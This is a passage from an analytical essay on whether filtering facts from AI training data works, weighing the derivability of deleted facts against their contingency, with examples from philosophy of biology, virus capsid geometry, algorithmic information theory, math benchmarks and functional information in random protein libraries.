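Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky objected that Beatty had confused a false generalization with one that doesn't apply. Mendel's law has the form "if A, then B", and an organism whose gametes don't split 50:50 may not meet condition A. Beatty replied that the law as usually stated applies to all sexual organisms, some of which break it. A defender could narrow the law to organisms living in whatever conditions favor a 50:50 split, but some of those organisms might evolve a different, functionally equivalent solution.

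Ereshefsky and Waters suggested narrowing the generalization in another way, to organisms that have the genes responsible for the 50:50 split and an environment in which those genes work normally. Beatty grants that this could produce a genuine law. But to rule out exceptions, someone would have to specify more and more of the chemical steps between the genes and the trait, and he thinks the result would be a law of chemistry.

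Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, has another argument. Let I stand for the initial conditions that led organisms to obey Mendel's law, and write the law as "if P then Q". The law is contingent on I. Now consider this longer statement:

(L) If I obtains at one time, then [if P then Q] will hold thereafter.

Mendel's law depends on I, but that is no reason to think that L depends on anything. Sober adds that Beatty's thesis is about causes, and scientists generally expect a noncontingent generalization whenever one event causes another. L can also be probabilistic. It could then give the odds of each outcome, which seems to help with Beatty's stronger sense of contingency.

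Some of the laws Sober has in mind are mathematical truths. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem, for example, fitness in a population increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Sober counts this as a law although nobody needs evidence to establish it. Beatty requires laws to be empirical, and Sober acknowledges agreeing with him that evolution has no empirical laws.

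L shows how someone who knew enough about the past could derive a contingent rule, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that I stands for. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, objects that the single letter hides a complicated and unstable set of circumstances, in which a small difference could lead to a very different outcome. She contrasts this with Fourier's law of heat conduction, which also depends on a condition, namely that the universe is not in thermal equilibrium. That condition has held since shortly after the universe began and is very unlikely to change.

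Mitchell places scientific generalizations on one scale for how stable their conditions are and another for how strongly those conditions determine the outcome. She concludes that it isn't helpful to ask whether a generalization is contingent, since all of them depend on something. Her account seems right as a description of science, but for a filter, strength of determination probably matters more than stability, because a reasoner can't derive which of several possible outcomes occurred, even if that outcome has been stable for billions of years, as the genetic code has.

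Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, keeps the traditional definition of a law but denies that only laws can explain. Suppose a biologist studies a field of plants for three years and finds that conditions there favor sexual over asexual reproduction. If those conditions have lasted for a hundred generations, they help explain why the plants produce most of their seeds sexually. They also support the claim that a plant in that field would have done worse if it had produced all its seeds asexually, but they don't show much about plants elsewhere. Brandon thinks the genetic code is similarly limited, though on a larger scale. He says it would be foolhardy to expect life on Mars to share our code unless that life had a common origin with ours.

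He also notes that physicists need to measure Planck's constant accurately only once, whereas biologists have to measure mutation rates, migration rates and the strength of selection again for each population and environment. If a filter removed one of these values, a model could not safely replace it with a value from another population or environment, though the removed value might already have been out of date.

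Raerinne (2015), in *Evolutionary Contingency, Stability, and Biological Laws*, argues that Beatty's stronger sense of contingency contains two arguments. The first is roughly that evolution might not have produced a given rule. It corresponds to what ecologists call trajectory stability, a system's tendency to reach the same end point from different starting points. The second is roughly that the rule might not continue to hold, which corresponds to constancy, a system's tendency to stay as it is. Raerinne thinks that Beatty and his critics concentrated on trajectory stability, although the argument from constancy makes the better case against biological laws. He may be right about laws, but derivability has more to do with trajectory stability, because a reasoner trying to recover a missing fact has to work out where evolution would have ended up.

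Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, defends two statistical laws of evolution. The first is that every reproductive event has some chance of producing variation in heritable features. The second is that the chance of producing an organism that can still reproduce, but varies enough to affect how biologists classify it, is much less than one. There would be no new species without the first law, and no species would last without the second. Creath considers these laws compatible with most of what Beatty wanted, because a long series of chance events would make evolution turn out differently if it were replayed.

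Creath's laws are plausible, but very little follows from them. They don't imply that there will be animals, let alone what any particular gene will look like. He also counts any correlation that isn't accidental as lawlike, such as the one between a lion's mane and its sex. By that standard biology has many laws, but people had to discover most of them by observation.

### The geometry of virus shells

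Morgan (2010) offers a counterexample to Beatty in *Laws of biological design*. Many viruses keep their genetic material in a roughly spherical protein shell called a capsid. Under a rule that Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug developed in 1962, such a shell has 60T protein subunits, where T = h² + hk + k² and h and k are whole numbers. Morgan accepts that evolution might never have produced spherical viruses but argues that the rule is still a distinctly biological law.

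The number 60 comes from the icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces and sixty rotations that leave it looking the same. A virus can build a shell with this symmetry from many copies of one protein, so it needs much less genetic material to encode the shell. But as Inference's *Mathematical Virology* explains, symmetry alone can account only for shells of up to 60 proteins, and most viruses have more. Caspar and Klug suggested that the proteins in a larger shell have similar rather than identical surroundings.

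The formula for T comes from a flat grid of hexagons. To fold the grid into a closed shell, one has to replace exactly twelve of the hexagons with pentagons. To get from one pentagon to the next, take h steps from hexagon to hexagon in a straight line, turn 60 degrees and take k more. By the cosine rule, the square of the direct distance is h² + hk + k². The first few values are:

| h, k | T | Subunits (60T) |
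|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 60 |
| 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 180 |
| 2, 0 | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 | 240 |
| 2, 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 420 |
| 3, 0 | 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 | 540 |
| 2, 2 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 720 |

A shell's subunits form 12 groups of five and 10(T − 1) groups of six, which makes 60 + 60(T − 1) = 60T subunits. No pair of whole numbers gives a T of 2, 5, 6 or 8, so the rule excludes shells of 120, 300, 360 or 480 subunits.

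Some viruses don't fit. *Structural puzzles in virology solved with an overarching icosahedral design principle* (Twarock and Luque, 2019) discusses Basilisk, a virus that infects bacteria and has 1,080 proteins in its shell. Dividing by 60 gives T = 18, which is impossible because the nearest allowed values are 16 and 19. Half of the proteins are of a larger, "major" type, and counting only those 540 gives T = 9. But this ignores 180 clusters of three smaller proteins that lie between the larger groups, and it gets the size of the shell wrong.

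Twarock and Luque propose a more general scheme. Besides the plain hexagonal grid, it uses three regular tilings that have triangles or squares between the hexagons, and each can be folded in the same way. The shell's area is larger than in Caspar and Klug's scheme by a factor of 4/3, 7/3 or about 2.49, depending on the tiling. Basilisk fits the 4/3 tiling, which gives it a T number of 4/3 × 9 = 12. Its measured surface area is 16,900 square nanometres, almost the same as the 17,000 of another virus that has an ordinary T = 12 shell.

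The scheme also predicts the shell size of HSTV-2, a virus that infects a salt-loving microbe. Biologists had classified the shell as T = 7, but in the new scheme its area should be 4/3 times that of an ordinary T = 7 shell. Its volume should therefore be (4/3)^1.5, or about 1.54, times as large, leaving room for a longer genome. The actual genome is about 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as those of comparable T = 7 viruses.

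These results are impressive, but they make it harder to defend Morgan's claim that the rule is a biological law. If the rule is that a shell of a certain construction must have certain numbers of units, it is a theorem of geometry and belongs under Beatty's (a). If the rule is that all spherical viruses have shells of that construction, Basilisk seems to refute it. Morgan could answer that the rule covers only shells made of one type of protein, or only the major proteins, but narrowing it this way brings it closer to the theorem. The wider scheme accommodates more viruses partly because it excludes fewer shapes. The geometry also isn't specific to life. Twarock and Luque note that the same shapes describe certain carbon molecules and geodesic domes.

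The geometry is derivable whether Beatty or Morgan is right, so their disagreement doesn't matter for a filter. Martín-Bravo, Gomez Llorente and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal Design Principles for Icosahedral Virus Capsids*, treated the subunits as points on spheres and reproduced known shell structures by minimizing fairly simple functions. They already knew the target structures and in some cases imposed the symmetry, so this is weaker than deriving a shell from nothing. But deleting a table of T numbers from a training set would achieve almost nothing, because anyone with the formula can quickly rebuild it.

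### Lenski's twelve populations

Biologists cannot replay the history of life, but they can run a small part of evolution several times. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors and kept them under the same conditions. Their growth medium contains citrate, which the bacteria could not at first use as food under those conditions. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one population evolved the ability to use citrate after 15 years and was still the only one to have done so after 30.

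This looks like Beatty's stronger sense of contingency, in which the same starting point and the same pressures lead to different outcomes. One possible mechanism is epistasis, where the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that later changes would not depend on earlier ones in this way if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* cites Lenski's experiment as a well-characterized case of historical contingency. It uses the term only for mutations whose benefit depends heavily on earlier beneficial mutations.

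One success in twelve populations is compatible with an underlying chance anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% (95% interval), so the experiment doesn't show whether evolving citrate use is very rare or fairly common. Minnich and Hovde (2025), who have disputed what the case shows about contingency, write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the absence of further citrate users gives an impression of contingency. The result is also specific to the conditions in Lenski's flasks, and bacteria under stronger pressure to use citrate might evolve the ability more often.

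There is also evidence that evolution repeats itself. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) argues against Gould by citing convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. For example, the rotating motor that drives a microbe's tail evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, a different group of single-celled organisms. Convergence is good evidence that some functions are predictable, but it doesn't show that the genes behind them are. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* found that history affected the viruses' genes but not the traits the researchers measured.

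### What this means for pathogen biology

A reasoner could recover some parts of pathogen biology much more easily than others. The possible shapes of a virus shell follow from geometry, but someone has to look at a particular virus to learn which shape it has. The mathematics of changing populations is also derivable. In Motoo Kimura's theory of neutral evolution, for example, chance matters more than selection for the fate of a gene when Ns is much less than 1, where N is the effective population size and s measures how strongly selection acts on the gene. Sober points out that biologists who argue about this theory disagree about the values of N and s in nature, which they have to measure, and not about the model itself.

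Sequences are different, because nobody could work backwards from a shell's geometry to one virus's sequence. Physics Today's *Thermodynamics explains the symmetry of spherical viruses* reports that shell proteins vary widely from one virus to another but assemble into the same few geometries. Even a harmless protein such as the jellyfish's green fluorescent protein, a chain of 238 amino acids, is one of 20²³⁸, or about 10³⁰⁹, possible chains of that length. Many of them might glow, but the principles of chemistry don't single out the one that evolved in the jellyfish.

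This supports P2 for exact sequences, as long as the reasoner has only general principles to work from. Related sequences would make the task easier, because related organisms inherit modified copies of the same genes. Different sequences can do the same job, which makes the exact one hard to derive but also means that someone may not need it.

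## Derivable by whom, from what, and at what cost

P2, the second premise of the derivability argument, is that a capable reasoner can rederive principles but not particulars. Both parts of this claim have counterexamples, since a reasoner can derive eclipse dates, which are particulars, but not the gravitational constant, which is part of a law. P2 also doesn't specify what the reasoner knows at the start or how much effort it may use.

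Derivability can be defined more precisely as a relation between a fact x, a body of knowledge y, a reasoner R and a budget t. The fact is derivable if R can start from y and arrive at x within t, without making new observations. R must also be able to tell that x is the right answer. Otherwise, a program that printed every possible sequence of a thousand coin tosses would count as deriving the sequence that occurred.

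In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that the work took him three years of Sundays. A laptop can now derive the same fact from the same arithmetic in a moment.

For a training filter, R is the finished model, y is what the model still learns after filtering plus what a user tells it, and t is the amount of computing someone is willing to pay for. The filter directly changes only y.

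### Ideal and bounded reasoners

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could analyse all this information. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. If the universe is deterministic, such a reasoner could derive any particular fact, including a record of coin tosses or the gene for green fluorescent protein, so P2 would be false of it.

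Laplace imagined an intelligence with complete information and unlimited power to calculate. A reasoner with unlimited computing power but only a physics textbook could not say how a coin landed yesterday, whereas a person with complete data about every particle in the room would have enough information but could never finish the calculation. Filtering training data removes information, and it makes calculation harder only if it removes a method that the model would then have to reinvent.

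Philosophers and logicians call the assumption of unlimited calculation logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka, someone knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation compatible with what they know. Anything that follows logically from their knowledge is also true in all those situations, so they know it too. This describes people poorly. For example, millions of people know the rules of chess, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the opening position, even though the rules determine the answer.

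Information theory makes a similar assumption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the usual definition, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because a reader with infinite computing power could decrypt them, but they may be worthless to anyone else.

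### Derivable, discoverable and report-only facts

A fact that a reasoner can't derive is discoverable if anyone with the right equipment and materials could learn it by observation or experiment, and report-only if an outsider can learn it only from a record or from someone who knows it. The physicist Louis Ridenour divided secrets into two kinds on similar grounds soon after the Second World War.

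Some facts are both derivable and discoverable, such as the date of an eclipse, which an astronomer can calculate or wait to observe. Facts can also stop being discoverable. Anyone in the room could see how a coin landed, but an hour later there may be nothing left to observe. The physicist Charles Bennett gives an example from nature in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012). The Sun's ratio of hydrogen to helium is evidence of its age, but its hot, turbulent gas probably soon destroys evidence of where sunspots were. The position of a sunspot in 1850 is therefore report-only, although anyone with a suitable telescope could have found it at the time.

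If people once worked something out, that shows it can be discovered, but not whether it can be derived. The people who found the melting point of silver used a thermometer reading that they did not have at the start, so their success doesn't show that anyone could have derived the answer without it. It doesn't show that derivation was impossible either, since a chemist may measure something simply because measuring takes less work than calculating.

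The argument that a model could rederive whatever people once worked out is stronger for games and mathematics. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero became better than people by learning from the rules alone, without any human games. Such a program could work out chess strategy even if every chess book were deleted from a training set. But the rules of chess are complete, so a computer can play out any line exactly, whereas simulations in chemistry use approximations and often need measured values as inputs.

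Reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments a discovery requires. If a baker's knowledge of starch narrows the right oven temperature to between 200 and 250 °C, testing that range in steps of ten degrees takes only six loaves. P2 applies at most to a model without access to a laboratory or the web.

### How much information is missing

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity measures how much someone would have to be told in order to get from y to x. It is defined as

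K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x },

where U is a general-purpose computer, p is a program and |p| is the program's length in bits. In words, it is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. If x follows from y by a short recipe, K(x | y) is small. If y is no help and x has no pattern, the program has to contain x itself.

A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be shortened much. As Finzi and colleagues explain, there are too few short programs to produce most strings, so the chance that a random string can be shortened by c bits or more is below 2⁻ᶜ. For 20 bits, the chance is less than one in a million. Someone without the record therefore needs about 1,000 bits of information that reasoning can't supply. The digits of pi also look random, but a short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants.

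The same measure clarifies the argument about people having worked things out once. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) states the classical bound for a deterministic process:

K(output) ≤ K(input) + K(program) + a constant.

If a research programme ended with much more information, in this sense, than it started with, the extra information must have come from outside. The melting point of silver, for example, came from measurements of silver.

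No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which implies that any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand, and cannot prove that any specific string has a complexity above it. A developer could therefore show that a fact is derivable by producing a short program for it, but could not in general prove that no such program exists. Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition is still useful because it gives exact meaning to claims such as "the overwhelming majority of strings are patternless". Bennett notes a partial way round the problem. Nobody can prove that a particular string is random, but one can prove that coin tossing produces random strings with high probability. The best evidence that a fact is underivable may therefore be how the fact came about.

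The measure also depends on the choice of programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for every x. This constant hardly matters for a long gene sequence, but it could easily exceed the roughly eight bits needed to write down an oven temperature.

The most serious limit is that K(x | y) does not account for running time. The factors of a number N have almost no complexity given N, because a very short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, even if this takes longer than the age of the universe.

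### How long the computation takes

Bennett's logical depth measures the missing quantity, time. Roughly, an object is deep if every short program that produces it takes a long time to run. One way to write this is

depth_s(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s },

where s is a small allowance, in bits, for programs slightly longer than the shortest. Without the length limit, depth would mean nothing, because a program that already contained the answer could always print it quickly. Bennett's own definition is slightly different. He calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in less than time d is itself compressible by at least s bits.

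Bennett also defines depth relative to something already known. One object is deep relative to another if every near-minimal program that computes the first from the second is slow. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers think, the factors of a large number are deep relative to that number. A program that contained one of the factors would be fast, but much too long to be near-minimal.

Depth explains why determinism is so little help in designing a filter. Bennett imagines rerunning the history of the Earth with a deterministic random-number generator in place of chance events. The organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program would generate all of them, but they would be about as deep as real ones. The gene for green fluorescent protein would in principle follow from a few lines of code, but finding it would mean running the program through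 billions of years of simulated evolution.

A record of coin tosses is shallow, because the shortest program for it prints it at once. Depth alone therefore doesn't show whether information is missing. Depth is also hard to establish, as Bennett writes that proving an object deep takes exponential effort and proving one shallow is impossible.

Leonid Levin's measure combines length and time in one number. *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives it as

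Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }.

The logarithm comes from a method for searching through all programs at once. The search gives each program of length l a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so a program that needs T steps finishes after about 2ˡ × T steps in total. The logarithm of that is l + log₂ T, so adding one bit to the program raises the measure by as much as doubling its running time. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Levin's measure is computable, but the search's constant factors are too large for it to be practical in this form. The trade-off between bits and time is also open to question, and Bennett counts it as an advantage of logical depth that it doesn't impose one.

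Researchers can instead fix the time limit in advance. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes Kᵗ(x | y), the length of the shortest program that produces x from y within t steps. Of these measures, this is the closest to the four-part definition, with the computer U in place of the reasoner.

But these measures all depend on the best program that exists, which a reasoner might never find. Finzi and colleagues give the example of pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is then little more than 128 bits, and Levin's measure is only slightly larger. To an observer who doesn't have the seed and can't search through all the seeds, the string looks like 1,000 coin tosses.

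### What a limited predictor can use

Xu and colleagues start from the observer instead. They choose a family V of predictors, such as all the neural networks of a certain size, and ask how well the best member of the family can predict an outcome Y with and without a clue X. A predictor f assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and the family's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member can achieve:

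H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

Usable information is the amount by which the clue reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no clue) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, let X be a randomly chosen position in the first billion digits of pi and let Y be the digit there. Without X, the uncertainty about Y is roughly log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Predictors that are given X and have time to compute the digit can reduce this uncertainty to zero, so for them X contains about 3.3 bits of usable information about Y. For predictors that have only a microsecond and no stored table of digits, X contains almost none.

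Computation can create usable information, but not ordinary information. Decrypting a message adds nothing to what a reader with unlimited computing power could have known, but it helps everyone else. The amount of usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. It is easy to predict the product of two primes from the primes, but hard to predict the primes from the product. Researchers can estimate usable information from examples, with statistical guarantees, if the family of predictors is simple enough.

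The main weakness of usable information as a measure of derivability is that it is an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single cases, which compares the probability that a predictor assigns to the right answer with and without the clue. The result can be negative, since a clue can mislead. But even this version depends on predictors chosen to do well across a set of similar questions. If Y is one fixed number, such as the gravitational constant, the family of predictors may include one with the number built in, which makes the uncertainty zero without any derivation.

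Finzi and colleagues avoid this by charging for the length of the predictor as well as for its mistakes. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X).

They call the length of that program "epiplexity", meaning the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can learn from the data. The remaining average penalty is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. For 1,000 coin tosses, the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is about 1,000 bits. If the observer has only polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator gets almost the same result, which is correct for someone without the seed. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

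Both quantities can also be conditional on a fixed text or an existing model, so in principle someone could measure how unpredictable a deleted passage remains to a reader who has everything else. This is promising, but nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the quantities by training neural networks. A developer measuring derivability for filtering would have to rely on estimates too. Finzi and colleagues also warn that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure it measures is relevant to any particular task.

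### Four facts compared

The table applies these measures to four facts. In each case, y is an ordinary scientific library without the fact, plus the number to be factored or the position in pi. A single digit of pi is too easy to guess, so the table uses 300 digits, or about 1,000 bits, the same as the coin record. The figures are rough and leave out small constants.

| Fact | Missing information, K(x \| y) | Time for a short program (depth) | Levin's measure, given y | Usable information for predictors limited to a day on a laptop |
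|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 digits of pi, starting at the billionth | Almost none | Minutes on a laptop | About 40 | About 1,000 bits, from the position |
| The two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number | Almost none | About 2¹¹² steps by known methods | About 112 | Almost none, from the number |
| A record of 1,000 coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | Almost none | About 1,010 | None |
| The gravitational constant to five figures | About 17 bits | Almost none | About 20 | No clear meaning for a single constant |

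The number completely determines its factors, but finding them is impractical on ordinary computers. A common estimate is that it would take 2¹¹² steps, or about 160 million years on a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second. A large enough quantum computer could do it much faster, so even here, whether the factors can be derived in practice depends on the reasoner. But anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them.

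Levin's measure gives the gravitational constant the lowest score in the table, though the constant is a standard example of something people have to measure. The score is low because the constant is short. Ignoring the power of ten, it has only 90,000 possible five-figure values, and a computer could list them all in an instant. But the list doesn't show which value is right, and if the library contains no relevant measurement, there is no way to check. This matters for filtering because many technical particulars are single numbers, which are short but not necessarily derivable.

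Whether the constant is derivable also depends on what else is in the library. Rearranging g = GM/R² gives G = gR²/M. Isaac Newton guessed that the Earth is five or six times as dense as water. Combined with the Earth's radius and surface gravity, that guess gives a G between about 6.1 and 7.3 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, fairly close to the measured value of 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹. If the library gives the Earth's mass as 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, the same formula gives 6.66 × 10⁻¹¹, an error of about 0.2%. Physicists know the mass that well only because they have measured G, so a filter that deleted G from every document but left in the Earth's mass would achieve very little.

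### How the boundary moves

Models are getting better at derivation very quickly. One of the clearest measures of this is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the most difficult problems in FrontierMath take a specialist several days. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, that a computer can check. The model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem.

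The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Two of the 43 are public, so this would mean that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones. According to the QbitAI article, Astra solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

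The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI corrected 12 original problems and removed seven, and Digital Applied (2026) notes that scores rose across the board after the corrections, presumably because some correct answers had not matched the old answer key. Epoch AI had also increased the token budget tenfold in November 2025, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Still, these changes seem unlikely to account for most of the rise.

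Leaked answers are another possible explanation, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 10 of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen, but only 5 of the other 28. The numbers are small, but leaked answers should have produced the opposite pattern. This doesn't rule out a leak for Astra, which is a later model.

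FrontierMath is relevant to derivation because each problem's statement, together with known mathematics, determines the answer. In the terms of the table, its answers resemble the digits of pi or the factors of a large number. Very little information is missing, but the models of July 2025 lacked the ability to find the right argument within the budget. Newer models may also have read more mathematics, so the scores don't distinguish a better R from a larger y. But nobody gave them the answers as data, which they would need for a record of coin tosses. GPT-6 Astra would have the same chance as any 2025 model of correctly stating the outcomes of 1,000 unrecorded tosses, one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

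More compute doesn't fully make up for a weaker reasoner. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run succeeded. The gains shrank as runs were added, and the share of problems solved seemed likely to level off below 50%. Better models have since scored well above that level on Tier 4.

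The boundary has moved a long way, but it hasn't disappeared. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave each model $300 per problem to prove or disprove them. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. But an OpenAI researcher said that they had also tried other major problems without success, so the ten are a selection of successes, while Adamczewski and Bloom fixed their list in advance. The researcher also said that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could spend far more.

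If a developer deletes a fact that y determines, the deletion protects the fact only until a model can derive it. In 14 months, models went from failing nearly every Tier 4 problem to solving nearly all of them. Facts that depend on missing information don't become easier to derive as models improve, but they can suddenly become available if someone publishes a measurement of them or another number from which they follow.

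## Finding a substitute instead of the original fact

P2 and P3 together imply that if a filter removes a particular fact that nobody can derive, the model will continue to lack it. Even if that's true, it may not matter much, because a substitute may work as well. A baker who loses a recipe can't deduce that it said 230 °C, but a loaf baked at 220 °C would probably be fine.

This also shows that P4, the premise that the hazard depends on the particulars, is ambiguous. A task may require some particular without requiring a specific one. For example, the oven has to be at some temperature, but not necessarily the one in the book.

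### Why contingent facts are often replaceable

Beatty argues that evolution could have turned out differently, partly because of functional equivalence, where different solutions do the same job. He compares natural selection to Rube Goldberg, the cartoonist who drew roundabout machines for simple tasks. Nobody would expect Goldberg to solve the same problem the same way twice, even with the same materials. Beatty uses the comparison to show that we couldn't have predicted the first machine. But if a second machine would also work, someone who loses the plans for the first doesn't need to recover them.

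Some simple arithmetic shows how the two are connected. Suppose there are N possible candidates for a job, M of them work, and history was equally likely to settle on any of the M. Then

log₂ N = log₂(N/M) + log₂ M.

The left side is the number of bits needed to specify one exact candidate. The first term on the right measures how hard it is to find any candidate that works, and the second measures how hard it is to tell which working candidate actually arose. If M doubles while N stays the same, one bit moves from the first term to the second. So the more working alternatives there are, the less a reasoner can infer about the actual solution from its function, and the less anyone needs to know that solution.

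This doesn't apply to every contingent fact. A record of coin tosses is contingent too, but a record of other tosses couldn't settle a bet on them.

### Functional information

The first term has a name, functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines it as

I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible candidates that do the job at least as well as some standard E. If every candidate meets the standard, the functional information is zero. If only one does, it equals log₂ N, the number of bits needed to specify that candidate exactly. Someone guessing at random would need about 2ᴵ attempts on average.

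One of the paper's examples is a ten-letter message telling the fire department about a fire at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN and MAINSTFIRE would both work, and the department would probably respond to some misspellings. The paper's guess is that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would bring a quick response. That gives about 37 bits (36 in the paper), compared with 47 bits for one exact message.

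For the loaf, suppose the oven has 251 settings, from 50 to 300 °C, and the 41 settings from 210 to 250 °C all give acceptable bread. Specifying the recipe's exact temperature takes about 8 bits, but finding a temperature that works takes only 2.6. A baker choosing settings at random would need about six loaves, on average, to get an acceptable one.

Working solutions need not resemble one another. The same paper examines Avida, a simulation in which short computer programs compete and mutate. The shortest Avida program for subtraction has five instructions, and an unrelated program with ten instructions subtracts by a different method. About one in a thousand random programs of roughly a hundred instructions could do at least one logical or arithmetical operation. That corresponds to about 10 bits of functional information, whereas specifying one such program exactly would take about 470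 bits.

The measure can be applied outside biology and computing. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a proposed law of nature that also covers minerals and stars. In principle it works for any set of alternatives with a clear test of success, which would include many technical recipes.

### Six trillion random proteins

*Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001) describes the best-known test with proteins, an experiment by Anthony Keefe and Szostak. They made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 amino acids in random order, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They chemically joined each protein to the RNA that encoded it, so they could keep the proteins that stuck to ATP, copy their RNA, make more protein from it and repeat the process.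 They ended up with four ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to each other or to any known biological protein.

In a report on the experiment, Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, gives their estimate that about one in 10¹¹ random proteins of this length would work. The two quantities are then:

- One exact sequence: 80 × log₂ 20 ≈ 346 bits
- Any sequence that works: log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits

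The difference is 309 bits. If the estimate is right, about 10⁹³ sequences of this length bind ATP. Nobody could deduce which of them Keefe and Szostak happened to find, but someone who only wanted a sequence that binds ATP wouldn't need to.

The estimate is rough. Four proteins out of six trillion is only one in 1.5 trillion, so the higher figure presumably allows for working proteins that the procedure lost. Brem points out that some of the early proteins seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP, so 10¹¹ random proteins might not contain one that works without RNA. Even if working proteins were a thousand times rarer than the estimate, that would add only 10 bits to the 37.

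Experiments with RNA give similar results. According to *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, about one in 10¹² or 10¹³ random RNA strands can act as certain simple catalysts. An experiment typically starts with about 10¹⁵ strands, so it should contain at least a hundred such catalysts before any selection.

### How hard it is to find a substitute

A defender of P2 can reply that all this was done in a laboratory. Keefe and Szostak found an ATP-binding protein by making trillions of candidates and testing them, not by reasoning, so the experiment shows that a substitute was discoverable, not that it was derivable. A language model with no laboratory could easily write down 10¹¹ random sequences, but it couldn't tell which ones worked.

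I think this reply is right, but the deleted fact is protected only from people who can't run the tests.

It also weakens as prediction improves, because a reasoner that could reliably calculate whether a sequence binds ATP would screen sequences on a computer. But people with a laboratory may need very little theory. Smith, Rosenow and colleagues note in *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* (2007) that this kind of search works without prior knowledge of a protein's structure or mechanism.

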